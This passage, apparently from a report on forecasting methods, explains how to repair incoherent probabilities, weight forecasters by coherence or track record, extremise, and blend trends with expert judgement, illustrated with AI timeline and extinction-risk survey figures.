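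Contradictory probabilities can cause losses even if a researcher doesn't bet, or would see the bookmaker's trick and refuse, because people act on probabilities in other ways. A government would be taking both sides of the losing bet if one ministry paid for mass retraining because HLMI is 45% likely, while another cut its fund for redundant workers because FAOL is only 15% likely.

### The nearest coherent pair

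A second argument uses a score for accuracy instead of bets. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues prove that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. If a set is already coherent, no other set can match or beat its score in every case. De Finetti had studied this for squared errors, which the Brier score uses. Predd and colleagues' proof covers every continuous scoring rule under which forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to rules that don't simply add up a penalty for each event.

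To repair the example, write h for the probability of HLMI and f for the probability of FAOL, and minimise

(h − 0.45)² + (f − 0.15)², with h no larger than f

The closest the two numbers can get to their original values without breaking the rule is to meet halfway, at 30% each. The table adds up the squared errors for the two events. (The Brier score is half of each figure.)

| By the date | 45% and 15% | 30% and 30% |
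|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 0.225 | 0.18 |
| Only FAOL happens | 0.925 | 0.58 |
| Both happen | 1.025 | 0.98 |

Geometry shows why this always works. In a square with the probability of HLMI along the bottom and the probability of FAOL up the side, the three possible outcomes are three of the corners, and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The pair 45% and 15% lies outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The squared error is the squared distance to the corner for the actual outcome, so the move reduces the error whichever outcome occurs.

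The guaranteed improvement is the square of the distance moved, here 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. That is small compared with the errors themselves, and it shrinks quickly for milder contradictions. If the two probabilities were in the wrong order by only four points, the guaranteed improvement would be 0.0008.

Any equal pair from 29% to 33%, not just 30% each, beats the original in all three cases. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, the nearest pair is about 27.5% each, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the two odds. The theorem therefore shows that the original pair is a mistake, but it doesn't determine which pair should replace it.

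### More than two probabilities

For a longer list of forecasts, an analyst first writes down every logical relation among the events: one implies another, two can't both happen, anything that happens by one date has also happened by a later date. A computer then finds the set of probabilities that satisfies all these relations and has the smallest total squared distance from the original answers. Researchers call this the coherent approximation principle.

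The relations have to be enforced together, because adjusting the probabilities to satisfy one can break another. Suppose someone gives HLMI 50% by 2040, FAOL 20% by 2040 and FAOL 25% by 2050. Repairing the 2040 pair alone gives 35% for each, but that makes FAOL less likely by 2050 than by 2040. The nearest probabilities that satisfy both relations are about 32% for all three.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues point out in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that repair is guaranteed to improve accuracy only when the relations between the probabilities involve just adding and subtracting. Conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe if HLMI arrives, involve multiplying probabilities. Collins and colleagues had some success repairing these too, but the support for doing so comes from tests rather than a theorem.

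### Giving coherent people more weight

The distance that repair has to move someone's answers is also a measure of how incoherent that person was:

ι = √(Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ is the original probability for event i and yᵢ is the repaired one. Under coherence weighting, people with a smaller ι count for more in the group's average. One common formula for the weight is

w = e^(−βι)

where the analyst chooses β. At zero everyone counts equally, and at very high values almost all the weight goes to the most coherent people.

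Suppose Gita gives the 45% and 15% from the example, so her ι is 0.21, and Hugo gives HLMI 20% and FAOL 30%, which is coherent. After repair, Gita's probability for HLMI is 30%, and a plain average with Hugo's is 25%. With β at 5, Gita has about a third of Hugo's weight and the average falls to 22.6%. Raising β to 10 reduces her weight to an eighth of his and the average to 21.1%.

The method requires two or more logically related answers from each person, but no record of their past accuracy. It can't be used on the contradiction between HLMI and FAOL in the AI Impacts surveys because each respondent answered only one of the two questions. The survey team uses a crude version when it discards answers that give lower probabilities for later dates, in effect giving them a weight of zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel would be a better place to try the full method because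 its members answer many related questions.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, report that repair and weighting together improved on a plain average by up to 30%. In their two experiments, 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 topics. For one topic, they gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. One group saw the four statements together. The other group went through all the other topics before returning to the same topic.

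Collins and colleagues reanalysed these answers and repaired everyone's probabilities before comparing the averages, so any remaining gain had to come from the weights. Weighting cut the average error by 21.4% with the best of many combinations of formula, β and group size, so a new user should expect a smaller reduction.

Weighting helped more when the related statements were far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will say 100%, 0% and 100% without trying to be consistent, even when the statements are dozens of questions apart, while one who is guessing will probably contradict themselves. In this experiment coherence was mostly a sign of knowing the answer. When Collins and colleagues based each student's weight on coherence on the other 59 topics, the gain was small for the spaced statements and almost disappeared for the grouped ones.

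That is discouraging for forecasts of HLMI, because nobody knows the answer the way people know about Armstrong. A researcher could be coherent about HLMI because she has thought hard about it, understands probability, or noticed that two questions were related. Collins and colleagues think that forecasting draws on both subject knowledge and skill with probabilities, which seems right, but we can't tell from the moon-landing result how much either would help in forecasting HLMI.

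The same reanalysis covers four experiments in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they had been given. Weighting cut the error in these experiments by as much as 38%, but the right answers followed from the rules of probability, so coherent answers were correct almost by definition.

Real forecasts are a better test. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang et al., 2011) used nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people gave for events connected with the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than repair without weights. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan et al., 2019), repair always helped, but the benefit of weighting varied and was weaker when the weights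 came from unrelated questions.

Fifty British intelligence analysts read about a fictional prisoner from one of four tribes and used statistics about the tribes to estimate the probability that he belonged to each. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% among analysts who worked in their own way and 177% among those who used a standard technique for comparing hypotheses. Repairing the probabilities cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging all 50 analysts' repaired answers cut it to 9. Giving extra weight to the more coherent analysts made the average slightly less accurate.

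Even the gain from repair is little evidence of the analysts' insight. Repairing randomly generated probabilities reduced their error from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion as for the analysts. When four probabilities add up to far more than 100%, scaling them down reduces the error however they were produced.

The formula can give full weight to people who answer 50% to everything. They often mean "I don't know", but 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite is coherent. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% throughout. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and with β at 100 the group's accuracy fell. Karvetski and colleagues' remedy is to judge coherence by relations that such answers break. For example, someone who gives 50% to Armstrong, 50% to Aldrin and 50% to "one or the other" has contradicted herself.

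### Tests that pick out good forecasters

If coherent people are generally more accurate, a short test of coherence could identify good forecasters long before their forecasts resolve. Studies by George Wright and others in the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that those studies were too small to detect a link, and that they let coherence errors in opposite directions cancel out while accuracy errors added up.

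Later studies did find a link between coherence and accuracy. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests whether people apply the rules of probability. In three tournaments that rewarded accuracy, scores on the scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait they measured. Ho and Budescu (2020) gave the scale to 243 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and found a correlation of 0.41 between scores and accuracy, which means the scores account for about 17% (0.41²) of the variance in accuracy.

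*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects results for many such measures. The table shows some from the same research group, with signs reversed so that a higher figure means a closer link with accuracy.

| Test | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coherence scale, 18 questions | 0.50 |
| Coherence scale, 9 questions | 0.39 |
| Completing number series | 0.34 |
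| Numeracy | 0.28 |
| Cognitive reflection (resisting tempting wrong answers) | 0.28 |

In the same review, people's accuracy on one set of questions correlated as highly as 0.75 with their accuracy on another, so a good track record, where one exists, deserves more weight than a good test score.

A larger project raises doubts about whether coherence is special as a sign of forecasting skill. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave people 20 short measures of reasoning, including the coherence scale, and asked them to forecast economic, political and entertainment statistics. The average test score correlated with accuracy at 0.70 among 170 people, and a similar score correlated at 0.67 among another 1,194. The full set took 103 minutes, but a 17-minute selection still correlated at 0.61 in the smaller group. That selection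 left out the coherence scale because other tests gave more information per minute. One of the best tests measured whether people judge a chance by the number of winning tickets and overlook the total.

The coherence scale may therefore work largely because it measures general skill with numbers and reasoning. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a one-hour test from the same project, accounts for 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. It includes real forecasting questions as well as reasoning tests, so it is partly a short track record. Its results suggest that using base rates well and updating correctly on evidence matter in addition to general intelligence.

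A measure that predicts individual accuracy isn't always the best basis for a group forecast. Ho (2021), in *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, compared several ways of combining forecasts in two samples. Keeping only the forecasts of the most coherent people worked better than any other method based on personal test scores. A purely statistical method that ignored who the forecasters were did even better, although statistical methods as a group gave less stable results.

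The forecasting company FutureSearch ran a similar test on AI systems in *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. Nine AI agents answered 1,430 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes the company knew but the agents did not. Good agents rarely broke the rules of probability outright, so FutureSearch had a model look for subtler conflicts, such as giving Russia an 8% chance of invading some European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance of invading Austria. No rule forbids this, but it implies a seven-in-eight chance that Austria would be invaded if any of those countries were.

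Agents whose forecasts needed less adjustment tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The adjustments improved all nine agents' Brier scores, four of them significantly, but the largest improvement was only 0.0031. Some of the improvement may have come from the reviewing model's knowledge of the world, since logic alone can't show that Austria is an unlikely target. FutureSearch considers consistency the best available guide to which agents to trust on questions decades away, but the test questions resolved within weeks or months, so this is still a guess.

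### Which answer was better informed

In the HLMI and FAOL example, repair sets both probabilities to 30%, halfway between 45% and 15%. Someone who trusted the HLMI answer would instead raise FAOL to 45%, and someone who trusted the FAOL answer would lower HLMI to 15%. Both pairs are coherent, but neither is sure to beat the original. If neither event happens, 45% for both gives a summed squared error of 0.405 instead of 0.225. If both happen, 15% for both gives 1.445 instead of 1.025. Choosing one answer over the other is a risk worth taking for anyone with evidence about which group of respondents had thought harder. The halfway point avoids that risk but ignores such evidence.

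The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much this choice matters. Its combined forecasts for 2047 were 50% for HLMI and around 15% or 20% for FAOL. The nearest coherent pair is about 34% for both. Weighting the two figures by the number of respondents would give about 40% instead, because more than twice as many people answered about HLMI. That may be a better estimate, but it isn't guaranteed to score better than the original contradictory forecasts, and it will score worse if neither event happens by 2047.

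It is also unclear whether any survey respondent was incoherent, since nobody answered both questions. A bookmaker could still make a sure profit by selling HLMI tickets to one group and buying FAOL tickets from the other, but he would be profiting from a disagreement between the groups. *Should we agree?* (2022), an essay on a philosophy blog, discusses arguments that members of a group ought to reach a consensus. Even if they should, averaging their numbers is only one way to do it, and it skips the discussion in which one side might learn something.

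Repairing forecasts can make them worse if the assumed logical relation is wrong. If respondents don't think of occupations as sets of tasks, 45% and 15% are answers about two different events, and both may be sensible. Replacing them with 30% would make the forecast too low for one event and too high for the other. Before repairing the answers, a survey team should show the same people both questions, explain how they are related, and let them revise their answers.

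A coherent forecast can be much less accurate than an incoherent one. A forecaster who gave HLMI and FAOL 1% each would satisfy every rule, but if both happened, her summed squared error would be 1.96, nearly twice that of the contradictory pair. The 2022 Hypermind forecasts for the MATH benchmark also had no logical fault but missed badly.

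## Weighting and adjusting forecasts by track record

Once some of a group's forecasts have resolved, an analyst can use the results to decide whose forecasts to count, how much weight to give each person, and whether to shift all the forecasts in one direction. The evidence that this works is decent for questions similar to those already scored, but much weaker for forecasts about 2060 or 2100.

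### Why combining forecasts helps

Taking the median of a group's forecasts requires no track record. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the XPT was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median was about as accurate as someone who beat 84% of the participants.

For averages, the gain comes from simple arithmetic:

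average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts

Suppose two people give probabilities of 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging therefore reduces error only to the extent that forecasts differ, and it doesn't correct an error everyone shares, such as expecting too little from language models.

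It also matters who is in the group, because enough weak forecasters can cancel the benefit of a larger group. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

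### Extremising

Extremising means moving a combined forecast away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. Forecasting researchers do it because each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence and is therefore cautious. If the forecasters could pool their evidence, they would be more confident than their average forecast suggests.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads as a fair one, so the odds that it was the one drawn rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. Suppose two forecasters both say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, the odds are 4:1 and the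 combined forecast should be 4/5. Because the individual forecasts are the same in both cases, an analyst can't tell from them alone how far to extremise.

A common formula raises the odds to a power a:

p′/(1 − p′) = (p/(1 − p))ᵃ

With a at 1 nothing changes, and with a at 2 a forecast of 2/3 becomes 4/5.

A later version of the paper, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), proves that under its model a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than hurt whenever forecasters differ in how much they know. The push should be larger when forecasters draw on different sources and smaller when they work together. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives similar advice for forecasts of quantities. People who forecast AI mostly read the same papers, benchmark results and METR charts, which is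 a good reason to extremise their forecasts very little.

This adjustment can also magnify a shared error. Satopää and colleagues assume that every forecaster is calibrated, and on AI benchmarks many were not. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Setting a to 2 would have lowered that forecast to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,800.

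Extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction. The model assumes that the event seemed 50% likely before anyone examined the evidence, but many AI milestones seem unlikely at the start. Suppose everyone starts at 5%, and two people find separate evidence that raises each of their forecasts to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75, so together they raise the probability to 54%. The formula with a = 2 would instead lower the forecast from 20% to 6%.

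Large collections of past forecasts don't suggest a general need for extremising either. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the combined forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A correction for one subject may therefore be wrong for another.

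### Cooke's classical model

In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way of weighting experts by their results. Analysts have since used this "classical model" for more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects including nuclear safety, volcanoes and invasive fish. Colson and Cooke (2018) describe the procedure in *Expert Elicitation*.

The analyst begins by writing test questions from the experts' own field. She knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. General-knowledge questions, such as what the population of Venice is, are no use because experts answer them no better than other people, and the results don't predict how well the experts will do in their field.

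For each test question, and each question of real interest, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many test questions, the true values should fall into the bins in roughly those proportions. To measure how far they depart from them, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

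where N is the number of test questions, pₖ is the probability of bin k, and sₖ is the share of true values that fell into it. T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. The expert's statistical accuracy score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this high through bad luck. (It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones:

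I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the plausible interval that bin k covers. The analyst chooses this interval for each question and averages I over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy × information, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off.

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they all put their medians in the middle of the plausible interval and the cut-off is 0.05.

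| Expert | Share of the interval covered by the 90% range | True values in each bin | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40% | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 46% |
| Jonas | 20% | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 54% |
| Kira | 10% | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0% |

Jonas has more misses than Ines, but bad luck could plausibly explain them, and his ranges are half as wide as Ines's. Kira's ranges are the narrowest, but half of the true values fell outside them. Narrow ranges typically can't make up for poor accuracy in real panels either, because accuracy scores vary by several orders of magnitude and information scores by a factor of only about three.

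The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead can produce a range that all the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if two equally weighted experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, the average range is 5 to 6.

### How well the classical model works

In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 test questions on topics such as fish catches. Their accuracy scores ranged from a few billionths to 0.45. A model that weighted experts by their performance gave all the weight to two of them. The combined forecast then had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally. The equally weighted ranges were also 34% wider on average.

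Those scores come from the same questions that determined the weights, so they exaggerate the benefit of weighting. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of an early comparison in which the model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. It also criticizes the comparison for using the model's own formula to decide the winner.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, dealt with the first problem by setting the weights from 80% of the test questions and scoring them on the rest, for every possible way of splitting the questions. The model beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. But the winner still depended on the model's own formula, and the whole gain came from narrower ranges. Average accuracy was slightly lower than with equal weights, at 0.43 compared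 with 0.54. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.)

For single best guesses, the same paper found that the plain average of experts' medians had an error 1.46 times as large as the median of their equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times as large as the median of the performance-weighted ones. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining those as distributions. Performance weights reduced the error by a further factor of only about 1.13, and this was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

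Still, chance alone does not explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see how much experts would differ by chance. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95% of the scrambled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

The weights for a particular panel can be unstable, though. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100% across splits. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their results support the method in general but not any specific set of weights.

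Experts' performance on test questions is a better basis for weighting their forecasts than their reputation. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance. They also report that weighting experts by citations can produce combined forecasts with unacceptably low accuracy. This is a reason not to assume that the most cited AI researchers give the best forecasts.

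### When the test questions share a cause

The accuracy score assumes that the test questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated tests with related questions and found that up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

One remedy is to divide T by a factor that reflects how much the questions overlap. If the ten questions in the example contained only as much information as five independent ones, halving T would raise Kira's accuracy from 0.014 to 0.15, so she would pass the cut-off and get 19% of the weight.

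Adding questions of the same kind helps very little. Calleo proves that if the underlying correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, no number of questions can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. Testing a panel of AI researchers on 50 language-model benchmarks from the same year might therefore give less reliable weights than testing it on 20 questions about benchmarks, revenue, robots and chip production spread over several years.

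The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is well suited to this method because its members give ranges as well as medians and keep answering new questions. The AI Impacts survey isn't, since its respondents don't answer test questions.

### Correcting for bias

If a group usually predicts dates that are too late, an analyst can move all of its forecasts earlier. One simple rule is to halve the time between the forecast and the predicted date. The table applies this rule to some of the forecasts that have resolved.

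| Forecast | Predicted wait | Half of that | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021: above 50% on MATH | 46 months | 23 months | 10 months |
| LEAP experts, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath | Over 50 months | Over 25 months | 13 months or less |
| AI Digest respondents, end of 2024: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 12 months | 6 months | Over 12 months |
| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code (at Anthropic) | 3–6 months | 1.5–3 months | 7–16 months |
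| *AI 2027*: a typical event placed a year ahead | 12 months | 6 months | About 16 months |

Halving improves the two forecasts that were too late, though not by enough, and makes the other three worse. It would probably have made the 2016 AI Impacts forecasts worse too, since even a milder shift worsened their score. A correction therefore has to be specific to a group and a kind of question. Typical experts' forecast dates for language-model scores have been too late, while company leaders' promised dates have been too early.

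The size of the correction matters a lot for distant dates. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, 24 years away. Halving that wait moves the date to 2035, and dividing it by 4.6, the factor by which Hypermind's forecasters overestimated the wait for progress on the MATH benchmark, moves it to 2028. Nobody has shown that an error measured on one benchmark over ten months applies to a forecast about the whole economy decades ahead.

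A correction fitted to 2022–2026 could also fail if the pace of progress changes. Suppose a forecaster expected METR's time horizon to double every seven months, but it doubled every four. She uses four months in her next forecast, but a chip shortage or a new law returns the doubling time to seven. After one year her forecast is 2.4 times the actual time horizon, and after two years it is six times the actual figure. Growth could also speed up again, which would leave the corrected forecast too low.

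Forecasters may already have corrected their past mistakes. Todd says he had fixed his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Moving his dates earlier now because of his previous record would correct the same mistakes twice.

A cautious analyst would apply only part of the measured correction. If past waits were too long by a factor k, based on n independent surprises, she could divide new ones by

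k′ = k^(n/(n + m))

where m is the number of surprises it would take to persuade her to go halfway (on a logarithmic scale). With k at 4 and both n and m at 2, k′ is 2. The choice of m is a judgment, but it forces her to count how many separate surprises she has actually seen, and for AI since 2022 the number is small.

### Trends as rivals and partners

Simple trend lines are hard to beat. In the XPT, extending the current trend did at least as well as individual participants and their combined forecast. Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasts, *Expert Political Judgment*, had similar results. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that Tetlock's experts did better than random guessing but had trouble beating extrapolations from base rates when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators one to five years ahead.

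The AI Digest survey provides a little evidence for basing forecasts on trends. The result on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, was 1.13. Epoch AI found that people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 were more likely than others to have started from past rates of improvement. But forecasters also need to check trends against what is possible. The highest achievable average score was about 1.82, and some respondents predicted more than that, apparently without considering the limit.

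Experts sometimes depart far from a trend. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of spending on AI training with the figures in a model by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI used 34% to 91%. Over ten years, the superforecasters' highest rate would multiply spending by 2.8, while Epoch AI's lowest would multiply it by 19. Anyone averaging the two should first find out why they differ so much.

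If neither side has a decisive argument, blending their forecasts is a sensible compromise. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40%, and the median expert gives a 10% chance that it will pass 80% within a year.

To get a trend-based probability, the analyst converts the scores to log-odds. The current score is −0.41 on this scale and the target is 1.39. If scores have been rising by 1.5 a year, extrapolating one year gives 1.09 (equivalent to 75%). That is 0.29 below the target on the log-odds scale. Suppose similar one-year extrapolations have had errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. The target is then 0.36 standard deviations above the prediction, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing it is 36%.

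The analyst can now average the log-odds of the two probabilities, giving the trend a weight w:

blended log-odds = w × ln(0.36/0.64) + (1 − w) × ln(0.10/0.90)

With equal weights the blend is 20%, and with two-thirds of the weight on the trend it is 25%. If there are enough resolved questions, the analyst can choose the w that would have given the best scores on them. If there are only a few, it is hard to be confident that other weights would do better than equal ones. The trend deserves more weight when the series is long and steady and the deadline is close. Judgment deserves more when the experts know about something that isn't in the data yet, such as a model that a lab has trained but not released.

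Blending expert forecasts with trend extrapolations can't cancel out their errors if both are wrong in the same direction. For FrontierMath in September 2026, the forecasts from LEAP's experts and every extension of the earlier trend were too low, so any blend of them would also have been too low.

### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about distant risks

All of these methods need results, but forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 won't have any for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether it would make a difference to trust instead the long-range views of the people whose short-range forecasts did best. It compared XPT participants' accuracy on resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

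Accurate participants were about as likely as inaccurate ones to be worried about 2100, so giving the accurate ones more weight would hardly change the group's estimates. This makes it hard to use near-term records to settle the argument about long-term risk.

This finding is weaker evidence that near-term skill is useless for distant questions. The institute could compare short-run accuracy only with long-run beliefs, because nobody can measure long-run accuracy yet. People who are good at short-range forecasts might also be better at long-range ones without being more or less worried than others on average.

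The test also had little chance of finding a modest link. Fewer than a quarter of the questions had resolved, and on many of those anyone could do well by predicting no change. Such questions don't separate good forecasters from mediocre ones very well, so luck probably explains much of the difference between participants' scores. Luck shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

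Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. If it were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the test would miss this one more than half the time. The results of the AI questions also largely share a cause, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions would.

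More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the odds shift ninefold in favour of the experts' view, but if he doesn't, they shift only about 9% towards the superforecasters' view, so the question will be informative only if he does. The Forecasting Research Institute also wants to see what the most accurate LEAP panelists believe about other subjects.

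Older long-range forecasts can't supply the missing evidence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked for evidence on them, notes that forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence and had unclear or weak incentives to be accurate. Most of the forecasts also lack a simple baseline to show how hard the questions were.

### Capabilities and politics

A forecaster with a good record on AI capabilities may not be as accurate about how societies will respond to them. Nardo argued this in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), using the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would be followed by models that write notes to themselves and then by agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a much bigger surge in AI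 propaganda than occurred, and he wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological versions. *AI 2027* also had China centralising its AI labs by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

Nardo attributes people's good predictions of capabilities to taking steady trends seriously, and sees no such trend in how Democrats will think about AI's dangers or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, so past success at predicting capabilities will deserve less weight.

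The argument is plausible, though two works with an author in common are a small sample, and Nardo already knew the results when sorting the hits from the misses. Similarly, the AI Digest respondents forecast benchmark scores well but expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Revenue fits the pattern less well, because forecasters who expected rapid technical progress underestimated revenue. Colson and Cooke, writing about experts in general, warn that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

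One response is to have AI researchers forecast when an ability will arrive and superforecasters forecast how governments will respond, so that each group forecasts subjects on which it has a record. But superforecasters' records cover ordinary political events, and a government facing AI that can replace most workers would have few precedents to follow.

### Adjusting a published estimate

A reader can apply these methods to a published estimate in six steps. One such estimate is the spring 2026 forecast by LEAP's median expert that METR's time horizon at 80% success would reach eight hours in 2030.

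1. Restate the estimate as a probability by a date. Here it means even odds by about mid-2030, 50 months after the survey.
2. Look up how the same people did on similar questions, and count separate surprises, not separate questions. These experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours in May. They were also too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but the three misses probably share a cause and should count as one or two.
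3. Extend the trend. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. At the slower historical rate of seven months per doubling, that is ten months, or early 2027.
4. Ask why the experts expect something different, and blend the two if there is no decisive reason. Averaging the waits on a logarithmic scale with equal weights gives √(50 × 10), or about 22 months, which is early 2028.
5. Don't correct the same error twice. The blend has already moved the date about two years earlier, so there is no case for moving it again because experts tend to be late. There is little case for extremising either, since all the panelists could see the same METR chart.
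6. Use the result only for the kind of question that the record covers. Early 2028 is a reasonable date for an eight-hour time horizon, but the same adjustment would have far less support if applied to the date of HLMI, and almost none if applied to a probability of catastrophe by 2100.

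## Probabilities of AI catastrophe and their use in policy

The chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity is probably the most important number AI researchers are asked to estimate, and it is the hardest to check. Median estimates in the main surveys range from under 0.4% to 10%. Even people who agree that these estimates are poor disagree about whether governments should use them.

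### The survey's extinction questions

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. In all three, respondents estimate the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause and the deadline differ. The results are from 2023.

| Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
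|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Every respondent also divides 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that it will exist at some point. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

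The 10% median for extinction through loss of control is inconsistent with the 5% median above it for extinction from AI advances in general. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The general question also covers other routes, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. The median for loss of control was also higher than the general one in 2022. Different people answered each question, so individual respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves.

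The contradiction is smaller than the doubled median suggests, because people answer in round numbers. On the general question, half of the respondents gave 5% or less and 47% gave 10% or more. Only about 3% fell in between, so the median would jump from 5% to 10% if a few people in every hundred changed their answers. The share giving at least 10% was only four percentage points higher for loss of control, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine. Replacing both medians with the nearest coherent pair would give 7.5% each, a number that hardly anyone chose on the general question.

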